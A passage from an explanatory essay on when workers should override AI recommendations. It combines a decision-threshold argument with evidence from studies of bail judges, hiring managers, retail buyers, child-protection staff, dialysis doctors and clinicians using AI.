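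Now suppose a new version of the AI is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases and her doubts work as before. She doubts 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 98 of the 980 right ones, so p is only 0.11. Acting on every doubt would raise errors from 20 to 106. Even if she noticed all 20 wrong recommendations, p would reach only 0.17, because 98 of her 118 doubts would still be false. Reducing her false doubts would help more. If she still doubted 12 of the wrong recommendations but only 1 per cent of the right ones, p would be 0.55 and overriding would reduce errors again, but only from 20 to about 18.

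The reliability of a worker's doubts can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. If tiredness doubled the false doubts of the worker in the first example, p would fall from 0.40 to 0.25.

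Mou and colleagues study learning to defer, which trains software to decide which cases to handle and which to pass to a person. The ideal rule in the standard version is to hand over a case when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. Their version also uses the person's recent record, so that fewer cases go to someone who has begun to make mistakes. It outperformed the standard method in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the human experts in those tests were simulated.

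Doubt can be useful even when it doesn't justify an override. Suppose the worker can get a second opinion that is always right and costs a fifth as much as a mistake. In the first example, checking all 150 doubtful cases would cost as much as 30 mistakes and leave 40 errors. The total, equivalent to 70 mistakes, is lower than the 100 from accepting everything or the 130 from overriding every doubt. With the improved AI, the checks would cost more than they saved. A company that lets its staff only accept or override rules out checking.

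### What the worker knows and the AI does not

Having seen thousands of cases, which often makes experienced workers feel entitled to override an AI, is a weaker reason to do so than it seems if the AI has the same file. Suppose the worker alone would get 85 per cent of cases right, the AI gets 90 per cent right, and their mistakes are independent. The worker is right and the AI wrong in 8.5 per cent of cases, and the AI is right and the worker wrong in 13.5 per cent. So when they disagree, the AI is wrong only 39 per cent of the time.

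In a decision with two options, a worker will be right in most of her disagreements with the AI only if she is more accurate than it overall. This is true whether or not their mistakes are independent, because the share of cases where only she is right, minus the share where only the AI is right, always equals her accuracy minus the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise finds that when the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, they do better by accepting more of its advice, and that this can hold even if they are poor at telling good advice from bad.

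A worker who is less accurate than the AI on average can still be justified in overriding it when they have private information, meaning something relevant about the case that the AI lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Similarly, a branch manager may know that an applicant's bankruptcy followed a natural disaster, which the lending software may have no record of. The software's good average record is little guide to its accuracy for an applicant when it lacks the most important fact about them.

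Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, describe this contribution as telling apart cases that "look the same" to an algorithm. Two applicants may have identical entries in every field, but the bank's employee knows that one has just lost his job. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such knowledge, which checks whether experts' judgments still help to predict the outcome among cases with the same recorded data. If they do, the experts may be able to improve on any algorithm trained on that data. An employer could run the test on past decisions before deciding how much discretion to give its staff.

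However, people do not always make good use of what they know. In an experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they had valuable private information. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something useful and not closely enough when they didn't, which increased prediction errors by 20 to 61 per cent. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used cut the error by 25 per cent, and steering them to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information cut it by 34 per cent.

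The effect of listing the inputs makes sense, because workers cannot tell what they know that the AI doesn't unless they know what it has already taken into account. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) reports that in many workplaces they do not. For example, a loan officer may reject a recommended approval because the applicant has large debts, not knowing that the software has already counted them. The debts then justify an override only if the software gives them too little weight, which is much harder to know.

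Professionals also confuse shared evidence with independent evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists performed better when they received contextual information that the AI lacked, but that the AI's predictions did not help them on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. A radiologist who sees a shadow on a scan and then learns that the AI suspects disease may feel she has two reasons for concern, although the AI may be reacting to the same shadow.

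Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model the consequences of this double counting. If a person and an AI have entirely different information, the person gains from the AI even if they combine the two sets of information imperfectly. If their information overlaps a good deal and the AI is weak, the person can do worse with the AI than without it.

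### Why better AI raises the standard

In the example, improving the AI reduced the value of the worker's doubts more than any change in her own skill did. The strength of a doubt is the share of wrong recommendations that prompt it divided by the share of right ones that do. In the original example, this is 60 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or 6. If the AI's error rate is e, acting on a doubt is worthwhile when its strength exceeds (B ÷ A) × (1 − e) ÷ e.

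| AI's error rate | Strength needed if both mistakes cost the same | Strength needed if a wrong acceptance costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 19 | 9.5 |
| 2% | 49 | 24.5 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.5 |

Suppose an AI errs 2 per cent of the time and a wrong acceptance is as bad as a wrong override. Overriding it then improves the decision only if the worker's doubt is more than 49 times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Vague unease will rarely meet that threshold, but knowing that the AI assessed the wrong patient's scan easily could. As the AI improves, workers need more specific reasons to override it, and habits learned on an older version become unreliable. A weaker doubt can still justify an override when the stakes are high. With the same AI, a doubt only six times as common when it is wrong is enough if a wrong acceptance is more than about eight times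 as bad as a wrong override.

The table also assumes that the worker's doubts remain equally strong, which may be too generous. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, warn that a medical model can improve on average while its remaining errors shift towards the cases that clinicians also get wrong. A clinician cannot correct an error she would have made herself, because she has no reason to doubt it. Two models may both be 90 per cent accurate, but one may catch errors that clinicians make while the other repeats them. Amoei and colleagues recommend that, before adopting a model, hospitals measure how often it and their clinicians err on the same cases. They have not yet tried this in a working hospital.

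Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, prove a related limit for rules that combine two answers using only each side's confidence. If the two sides' errors are too strongly correlated, no such rule does better than the more accurate side alone. Their simple formula for the limit is exact only when both sides do little better than guessing, so it gives no usable cut-off for an accurate system. The result still suggests that a worker who relies on the same evidence as the AI and makes the same mistakes has little to add.

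Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, show that people may have little room to improve on an AI's answers. They gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini and to people recruited online, covering knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and the detection of deception. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 per cent of items. Passing questions to people based on how confident they and the model were raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was no help in choosing which questions to hand over. The people also saw the same material as the model, so they lacked the private information that a bank employee who has spoken to an applicant could use to correct the AI.

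Amin and colleagues conclude that AI acting alone will eventually outperform people who use AI, if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This conclusion depends on people continuing to combine their own information with the AI's badly. Having more information could never make a person do worse if they combined it perfectly, so the conclusion supports training people as much as it supports automation.

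### Why override rates mislead

The number of overrides does not show whether they helped. When there are two options and both mistakes are equally serious, overriding changes accuracy by r × (2q − 1) compared with always following the AI, where r is the share of cases in which the worker overrides and q is the share of those overrides that are right. An override rate of 20 per cent raises accuracy by four percentage points if 60 per cent of the overrides are right and lowers it by four if only 40 per cent are.

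*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides data for testing this. It collects seven studies in which clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The figures below come from counts of each combination of right and wrong answers.

| Task | Final decision differed from the AI | Share of those decisions that were right | Accuracy compared with always following the AI |
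|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 22% | 37% | −5.6 points |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 21% | 41% | −3.6 points |
| Knee scans | 29% | 45% | −3.0 points |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 16% | 48% | −0.5 points |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 21% | 60% | +4.3 points |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 15% | 74% | +7.3 points |
| Spinal X-rays | 28% | 69% | +10.4 points |

Clinicians overrode the AI equally often on ECGs and ulcerative colitis, but this made their decisions worse than the AI's in one study and better in the other. Overrides were most frequent for knee scans and spinal X-rays, where they also had opposite effects. Five of the studies used a simulated AI, so the table provides little evidence of how good real tools are, but it still shows that the override rate alone doesn't indicate whether overriding improves decisions.

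Campagner and colleagues prove that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always keeps an answer they agree on, the pair can beat the AI only if more than half of the overrides are right. This is the equal-cost threshold applied to all overrides together. In the four studies where overrides lowered accuracy, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly or clearly better.

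They also suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, which they call a "dominance trap". Their counts point more to people rejecting correct advice. In the ECG study, clinicians kept a wrong answer against correct advice 102 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 12 times, so they would have gained more from trusting the AI than from challenging it.

A worker's overrides can improve accuracy overall even when one kind of override reduces it. Suppose a worker makes 100 overrides based on facts the AI lacked, of which 80 are right, and 50 based on a general impression, of which 15 are right. Together, her overrides correct 95 errors and introduce 55, a net gain of 40. Without the 50 based on a general impression, the net gain would be 60.

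To judge whether staff override well, an employer should therefore look at when they do it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, make the same argument about AI agents that decide when to involve a person. In their maze game, an agent and a human each controlled a figure, and either could reach the target. Three capable models involved the human in about 80 per cent of opening moves when the human's route was shorter, and almost never otherwise. A weaker model, Command R, did not ask for help more often when the human was closer. The average rate of human involvement would not distinguish an agent that delegates sensibly from one that needs help everywhere.

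The equivalent at work would be an override rate that rises when workers report a missing fact and stays low in ordinary cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two causes of lost accuracy, which are following the AI too often or too seldom overall and failing to tell good advice from bad. Telling staff to override more, or less, can address only the first. If they cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, a new target only replaces wrong acceptances with wrong overrides, or the reverse.

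### Signs for and against overriding

Some reasons for doubt are strong because they seldom arise when the AI is right. Four of them favour an override, or at least a closer look:

- Facts missing from the input: the patient told the nurse about a new symptom that is not in the record. The fact has to matter for the outcome, and the worker should have good reason to think that the AI did not receive it.
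- A case unlike the training data: the AI learned from adults and the patient is a child, or a firm applies for credit a week after a flood closed the town. The AI's usual error rate may not apply. This makes an error more likely without showing which way the AI has erred, so a second opinion is often better than an immediate override.
- An error in the data: somebody typed a monthly income as an annual one, or attached another person's file. If correcting the entry and running the system again is possible, that is safer than guessing what it would have recommended.
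- A legal or ethical bar: the recommended action is unlawful or violates a professional duty. At naviHealth, some case managers knew that Medicare counted a patient's intravenous antibiotics as skilled care, whatever the estimated length of stay.

A legal or ethical bar differs from the other three because it removes an option. A worker should not carry out an unlawful recommendation, even if the prediction behind it is accurate. The threshold applies to the options that remain.

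Amoei and colleagues list warning signs in the output of generative AI: invented content, citations that do not support the claim, agreement with an unsafe premise, and answers that change when the model runs again on the same case. They also recommend that reviewers look more closely at rare, atypical and high-stakes cases. High stakes lower the threshold for an override when wrongly accepting the AI's advice would be worse than wrongly rejecting it, even though they do not make the AI more likely to be wrong.

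Other reasons feel persuasive but barely change p:

- Long experience, unless the worker can say what is different about this case or has a better record than the AI on cases like it.
- Disagreement alone, when the AI is usually the more accurate of the two.
- A fact the AI has already used, such as the debts on the loan application.
- A striking recent mistake. One memorable failure says little about the next case unless the two share a cause, such as the same faulty data feed.
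- Dislike of the outcome. A loan refusal can be sad for the applicant and still be correct.

None of these shows that the AI is right, either. A fluent explanation doesn't show it, because a generative model can produce one equally well for a wrong answer.

### Workers who misjudge the odds

The obvious objection to the threshold is that workers cannot estimate p. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this objection. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could reconsider. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 219 cases, either the physician or the AI was right at first, but not both. The AI was right in 171 of these, so p for this kind of disagreement was about 0.22.

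The physicians did somewhat better than chance at telling these cases apart. They kept 31 of the 48 answers that they had right and the AI had wrong. But they also kept 61 wrong answers when the AI was right, so only about a third of the answers they kept were correct. They got 141 of these 219 cases right, and would have got 171 right if they had always followed the AI.

When physicians were misled, a citation was often the reason. Physicians whose own answer was right nearly always kept it (23 of 25 cases) if they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but kept it in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the gap is large. Citations were still useful on the whole, because physicians were much more willing to accept correct advice when a source seemed to support it. A citation is evidence, but the physicians gave misleading ones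 too much weight.

The objection shows that workers should not be left to guess, but they still need an estimate of p, because always following the AI assumes that p is always below the threshold, and always trusting the worker's judgment assumes the reverse. The estimate doesn't have to be exact. The software that Pollack and colleagues built recommends a route for a kidney only if the whole range of plausible probabilities lies on one side of the threshold. It settled 93.5 per cent of 21,574 test cases and set aside the rest for closer review, though in the study a more complex model stood in for the human reviewer. A worker can apply the same idea by checking a case further when different reasonable estimates of p would lead to different choices.

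Employers can also estimate p for a type of doubt, which a single worker cannot easily do. If staff record why they disagreed with the AI and the company later finds out who was right, it can tell them, for instance, that the AI was wrong in 35 of the last 50 cases with a missing medical record. Such figures are hard to get when the company never finds out who was right, as when a bank refuses an applicant and does not learn whether they would have repaid.

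Better signals from the AI would also help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested an AI that was right only 55 per cent of the time but whose confidence almost perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The experiment compared it with AIs that were right 66 per cent of the time but had less reliable confidence, and confirmed that a less accurate AI can be the more useful adviser. Xu and colleagues' results show that an AI's confidence is not always this informative.

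*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) offers another answer for people who do not know how good the AI's information is. If the AI and the person tend to make mistakes on different cases, some strategies guarantee an improvement even without that knowledge. But this condition is hard to meet, since difficult cases are often difficult for both.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) would avoid much of the problem by dividing cases between people and the AI. In their study, people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave uncertain cases to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. This policy seems right for routine work in which people and the AI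 see the same evidence. It is riskier when people have information the AI lacks, since the AI can be confident only because it lacks that information.

### Harms that fall unequally

The threshold minimises total cost, but the total can hide who bears it. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose that 800 applicants have regular salaries and 200 have irregular incomes. The AI is wrong about 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second, so its overall error rate is still 10 per cent. The worker is as good as before at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

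| | Regular income | Irregular income |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 60 |
| Justified doubts | 24 | 36 |
| False doubts | 76 | 14 |
| p when the worker feels doubt | 0.24 | 0.72 |

Over all cases p is 0.40, so if both kinds of error do equal harm, a company that looked only at this overall figure would tell the worker to ignore her doubts. That would be a mistake in the cases of people with irregular incomes, where the AI makes most of its errors. If she overrode only in those cases, total errors would fall from 100 to 78. An employer needs error rates for different kinds of case, because a single rate for the whole system can lead it to suppress the most useful overrides.

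Workers' biases can lead to overrides that make decisions worse. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes a tool used in Kentucky to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Judges were more likely to override a low-risk score if the defendant was Black. If those extra overrides reflected prejudice rather than relevant facts, they were wrong more often and kept people in jail who would otherwise have gone home. A judge who believes p is higher for some defendants should be able to say what the score left out.

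Assigning values to A and B also involves a moral choice. Wrongly overriding a low-risk score may keep a defendant in jail for weeks, and wrongly accepting one may put a stranger in danger. An insurer that counts only its own money will treat a wrongly refused claim as cheap and a wrongly paid one as expensive, and so will set a high threshold for overriding refusals. The formula cannot correct for that, but whoever chooses the ratio has to state it, which makes it easier for others to object.

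### Decisions that owe someone a hearing

Some people would object even if the AI were more accurate for everyone and the harms were fairly counted. They would say that a person facing jail, the loss of a child or the end of a benefit is entitled to put their case to someone who can understand it, and that deciding without listening to them would wrong them even if the decision were more accurate.

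Policymakers often cite human discretion as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes official documents that treat it as essential for protecting values such as human rights. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania defended its child-welfare screening tool partly by pointing out that supervisors had full discretion over its recommendations. But that discretion protects people only if supervisors have the time and confidence to use it.

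Discretion can also serve an institution's purpose. *Discretion in the Loop* is about college advisers, who learn things from students that are not in the data and choose how to help them. It argues that personal connection and trust matter in this work, so questions about discretion go beyond whether it improves results. A student may benefit from talking to an adviser whether or not the adviser follows the algorithm's suggestion.

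This objection is a sound reason to hear the person, but the threshold applies to the decision made afterwards. Hearing someone out also tends to bring out private information, so it can improve accuracy as well as show respect. A claimant has had a proper hearing even if the official listens, finds nothing that the AI missed and upholds its recommendation. The hearing is not a proper one if the official, like the loan consultants at the German bank, lacks the power to change the result.

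## What records and trials of overrides show

The threshold rule shows when an override should improve a decision. To test whether workers' overrides do, researchers must compare the results with what would have happened if the workers had followed the AI, which they usually can't observe. The most useful studies estimate that missing outcome.

Most of these studies concern older prediction tools, which turn a fixed list of facts, such as past arrests or questionnaire answers, into a score or a colour. Such a tool cannot read a letter or argue for its answer as a language model can, and staff often had information about the case that the tool lacked. The studies are good evidence of how well people choose when to depart from a recommendation, but weaker evidence of how often departing from today's AI would be right.

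### Bail judges

A bail judge in the United States decides whether someone charged with a crime goes home or stays in jail until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 such cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of being arrested again. It recommended detention for people with the highest re-arrest score, about 16 per cent of cases, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins. Judges could ignore the recommendation for any reason.

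Judges departed from the tool's recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They released 54 per cent of the people it would have detained and detained 12 per cent of those it would have released, including people who could not pay the bail. Some of these overrides could occur because a judge is more lenient or stricter than the tool's designers, which is a difference in policy rather than skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared that group with the 80 per cent whom the tool scored as lowest risk. The better group is the one with fewer people who then missed court or were arrested again.

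The two lists differ, however, and some people on the tool's list had stayed in jail, where they could not miss a court date, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. To get around this, the researchers used the duty roster. Defendants went to whichever judge was on shift, so different judges saw similar people, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Their cases show roughly how often such people get into trouble when almost all of them are released. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers extended the trend across judges to the point where a judge would have released everybody.

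On this comparison, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. Nearly 70 per cent overrode no better than if they had chosen defendants at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the tool.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked alike on paper, so the difference had to come from how they used facts outside the score. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The stronger judges did better than this algorithm, which suggests that what they added from outside the record was useful. The weaker judges did worse, so what they added was mostly noise.

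Judges in this city had little chance to learn much from the defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges seldom asked a question. The report contained some facts that the score left out, such as homelessness or an officer's note about a threat to a witness. If a court gave judges half an hour with each person, their overrides might be better, or they might only be more random.

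The result also depends on what judges are trying to achieve. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the comparison fairer than it would be in sentencing, where judges have several aims. The findings were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences. But their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the successful 10 per cent, so the court could not have used them to decide which judges to trust.

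### Hiring managers and a coloured test score

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) found a similar result in hiring, though with a weaker design. It studied 15 firms that recruited for the same low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online questionnaire rated applicants green, yellow or red, and firms encouraged but did not require managers to consider the colour. The records cover about 91,000 hires by 445 managers after the test was introduced. The study judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the first weeks were spent in paid training.

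Introducing the test at a site made new workers stay about a quarter longer, though this result comes from firms that had chosen to buy such a test. The study counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant with a lower colour rating while one with a higher rating went without a job. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires three greens and two yellows. Each of the two yellows was hired ahead of seven higher-rated greens, which makes 14 exceptions out of a possible 50, or 28 per cent. The average rate in the study was 22 per cent.

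Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays 6 to 7 per cent shorter, even among managers at the same site. That alone doesn't prove that the exceptions were mistakes. The researchers could see who took a job but not who had turned one down, so a manager whose green applicants all refused would appear to have overruled the test. But the pattern held when they looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy.

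They also followed some applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Among these, greens stayed roughly 14 per cent longer, and yellows roughly 12 per cent longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too uncertain to be strong evidence. In the six firms with figures on hourly output, they found no evidence that exceptions brought in faster workers.

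Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many exceptions came from bias or mistaken judgment. They do not rule out that managers had useful knowledge, since a manager could make ten good exceptions and thirty bad ones. These recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they may seldom have found out how an exception turned out. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's impressions to be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

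### Where overriding paid in the shops

A car parts retailer tested its buyers' overrides of a tool that flagged poorly selling products for removal from its shops. The buyers rejected more than half of the tool's suggestions and kept the products, and the company wanted to know whether they did so out of pride or knowledge. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports the results of carrying out the overrides in some shops and ignoring them in others chosen at random.

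A 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products compared profits with and without buyers' overrides, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). When a buyer insisted on keeping a brake part, for example, the company kept it in one group of shops and removed it from the other. Overall, the overrides lowered profitability by 5.77 per cent.

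For products new to the market, though, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent. They lowered it for established and declining products, which made up the vast majority. The tool forecast demand from past sales, local car registrations and the weather, and a new part has hardly any past sales. But buyers said in interviews that they talked to the manufacturers that supplied them all the time. Manufacturers see which parts are starting to fail before independent shops do, because the owner of a car under warranty goes to the dealer for parts, and the dealer orders them from the manufacturer.

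The buyers therefore had valuable information that the tool lacked about new products, but they overrode the tool on every kind of product. If the company had kept only the overrides on new products, it would have gained on those and avoided the losses on the rest. This explanation rests on interviews done afterwards, and the trial covered a single retailer, but the size and direction of the difference are what one would expect if the tool was weakest on the products with the least history.

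### Child-protection staff and a faulty score

Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child would end up in care reached 18, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores for some families.

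De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores that staff saw. Staff investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but afterwards they chose more high-scoring cases and fewer low-scoring ones, so they had not ignored it.

Staff also did not follow wrong scores blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, against about 30 per cent of the rest. What investigators found on later visits supported these decisions. They opened a case or offered services in more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, against 15 per cent of the others with the same displayed score.

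Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the very top of the scale. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases marked mandatory, and still investigated 57 per cent of those marked only because of the fault. Scores that were too low may have been easier to spot because a caller's account of an injured or frightened child can show that a low score is wrong, whereas few phone calls can prove that a family is safe.

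De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Staff could open the original records, which showed the correct history even though the tool had read it as zero. They had also worked without a score for years and knew how to read those records, which someone hired after 2016 might never have learned. The tool displayed no inputs or reasons, and the researchers cannot say whether an explanation would have exposed the fault or persuaded staff to stop checking. The study used the corrected score as its benchmark, but that score is also a prediction, and no one knows what visits would have found for families who were not visited.

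*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the same county's tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the staff who used it. This matters for fairness, but it does not show that staff picked the right families.

Better evidence on that comes from another county, whose tool predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial with a sample of 4,681, randomly choosing the reported families for which a team of about five social workers could consult the score. They then linked the children to hospital records from across the state. Those records cover children whether or not anyone investigated the family, so the researchers could also see what happened after a decision not to visit.

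Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injuries. The teams investigated the same share of families in both groups, so the gain came from choosing different families. They did not simply visit more of the families with high scores. The score predicted how much danger a child was in, but the teams also had to judge whether another visit would change anything. A family with a long history and a social worker already visiting every week might score 19 but gain little from another investigation, while a family with a middling score might gain a lot if a violent new partner had moved in. The teams' notes fit this account, because they wrote more about family structure and recent changes when they had the tool.

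Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. Unlike the 21 per cent figure, this estimate rests on modelling, because the law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the tool decided everything. The outcomes also differed slightly, since the tool predicted removal from home and the hospital data covered injuries. This difference is a fair part of the case for keeping people in the decision. Even when a tool is excellent at predicting what its designers could measure, staff are needed to consider what they could not.

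### Kidney specialists and a dosing tool

The largest record of professionals accepting and rejecting AI advice comes from dialysis clinics. Most dialysis patients need treatment for anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood, and doctors adjust the dose of a drug that stimulates red blood cell production. Too low a dose leaves the patient exhausted, and too high a dose raises the risk of serious complications and death. Guidelines set a haemoglobin target of 10 to 12 grams per decilitre. A company that runs a chain of clinics built a neural network that simulates the effect of different doses and recommends one after each monthly blood test.

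In the doctoral dissertation *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare Organizations*, Preti started with about 1.5 million of these recommendations, made between 2013 and March 2024. Preti analysed 584,379 of them, chiefly because the analysis left out every doctor's login with more than 200 recommendations a month, which several people had probably shared. Of those analysed, doctors accepted 55.3 per cent, rejected 41.4 per cent and ignored 3.2 per cent.

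The doctors rejected advice far more often than the bail judges did, and habit explains much of this. After adjustment for the patient, the doctor and the clinic, doctors were about 30 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation that kept the previous dose than one that changed it. They also accepted advice more readily when a guideline clearly supported it. Compared with a routine dose for a patient within the target haemoglobin range, acceptance was 23 points higher when the tool advised against the drug for a patient above the target, and 37 points lower when it advised against the drug for a patient below the target. The latter happened only 222 times.

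Doctors with longer service in the company's clinics accepted somewhat more of the recommendations. Preti had expected the opposite, based on research on experts who resist algorithms. Differences between clinics accounted for about a fifth of the variation in acceptance, more than twice the share from differences between individual doctors. Two doctors with the same training may therefore treat the same recommendation differently because of what their colleagues usually do.

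Preti did not test whether the rejections helped patients. Some doctors probably knew about a recent bleed or an infection that made the suggested dose unsuitable. Others may have left the dose alone because changing it would need a justification. Earlier studies linked use of the tool with better results for patients, and doctors rejected changes so often that some of the rejections were probably wrong. Doctors may also have been wrong to accept some recommendations to leave the dose alone.

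### When the AI is the stronger partner

Laboratory experiments can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using cases whose answers the researchers already know. Agarwal and colleagues did this with radiologists and past patients' scans. Their AI was more accurate than nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, as the previous section described. Most of the radiologists would have done better by deferring to the AI than by combining its predictions with their own judgment.

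Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found that across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed greater gains. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

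That average calls for some care because it compares the combination with the better of the two, which is a demanding standard. A hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its new software will be more accurate, and a combination that never does best may still be safer than choosing the wrong one. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most professionals had access to strong language models. AI has since become the better of the two in many more tasks, so by the logic of the meta-analysis, overrides now do harm on balance in more tasks.

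Trials with clinicians have had similar results. Preti cites several studies from 2025 in which generative AI equalled or outperformed them. In one, McDuff and colleagues gave 20 clinicians 302 difficult published cases and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses for each. The clinicians' lists included the correct diagnosis in 44 per cent of cases when they had search engines and their usual references, and in 52 per cent when they also had the language model. The model's own lists included it in 59 per cent. The model helped the clinicians, but they still did worse than the model alone because they left out diagnoses it would have included.

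The counts from Chanda and colleagues' dermatology questions imply that the AI alone would have been right about 87.5 per cent of the time, five percentage points more often than the physicians who could overrule it. With perfect judgment about when to override the AI, the physicians would have been right 94 per cent of the time.

These trials put clinicians at a disadvantage in one respect, because everyone worked from the same written case and the clinicians had no private information. A doctor in a clinic can see that the patient is limping or ask whether anyone else in the family is ill. The trials therefore measure overrides based on a different reading of shared evidence, and the value of those is now small and often negative. They do not measure overrides based on private information, which helped the parts buyers. Grimon and Mills also found a gain from staff who had heard more about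 the family than the tool could use.

Workers can override an error in an AI-written draft only if they notice it, and the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors. Human review may be more necessary for a contract that a language model has drafted with one bad clause than for a scoring tool's output, but also less effective.

### What good overriders do differently

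In each of these workplaces, people who overrode well and those who overrode badly had the same power to override. Among the bail judges, the two groups also overrode equally often and did not differ in years of experience or politics. The stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but there were so few of them that this may be weak evidence about other courts.

When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about how they decide whether to require money for release, the stronger judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic facts such as race. In their decisions, the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warnings in the officer's report, which predict a good deal. The score includes none of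 these facts, so telling judges to use what the tool lacks would not have been enough without also telling them which of those facts mattered.

The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low scores, but misconduct did not detectably change.

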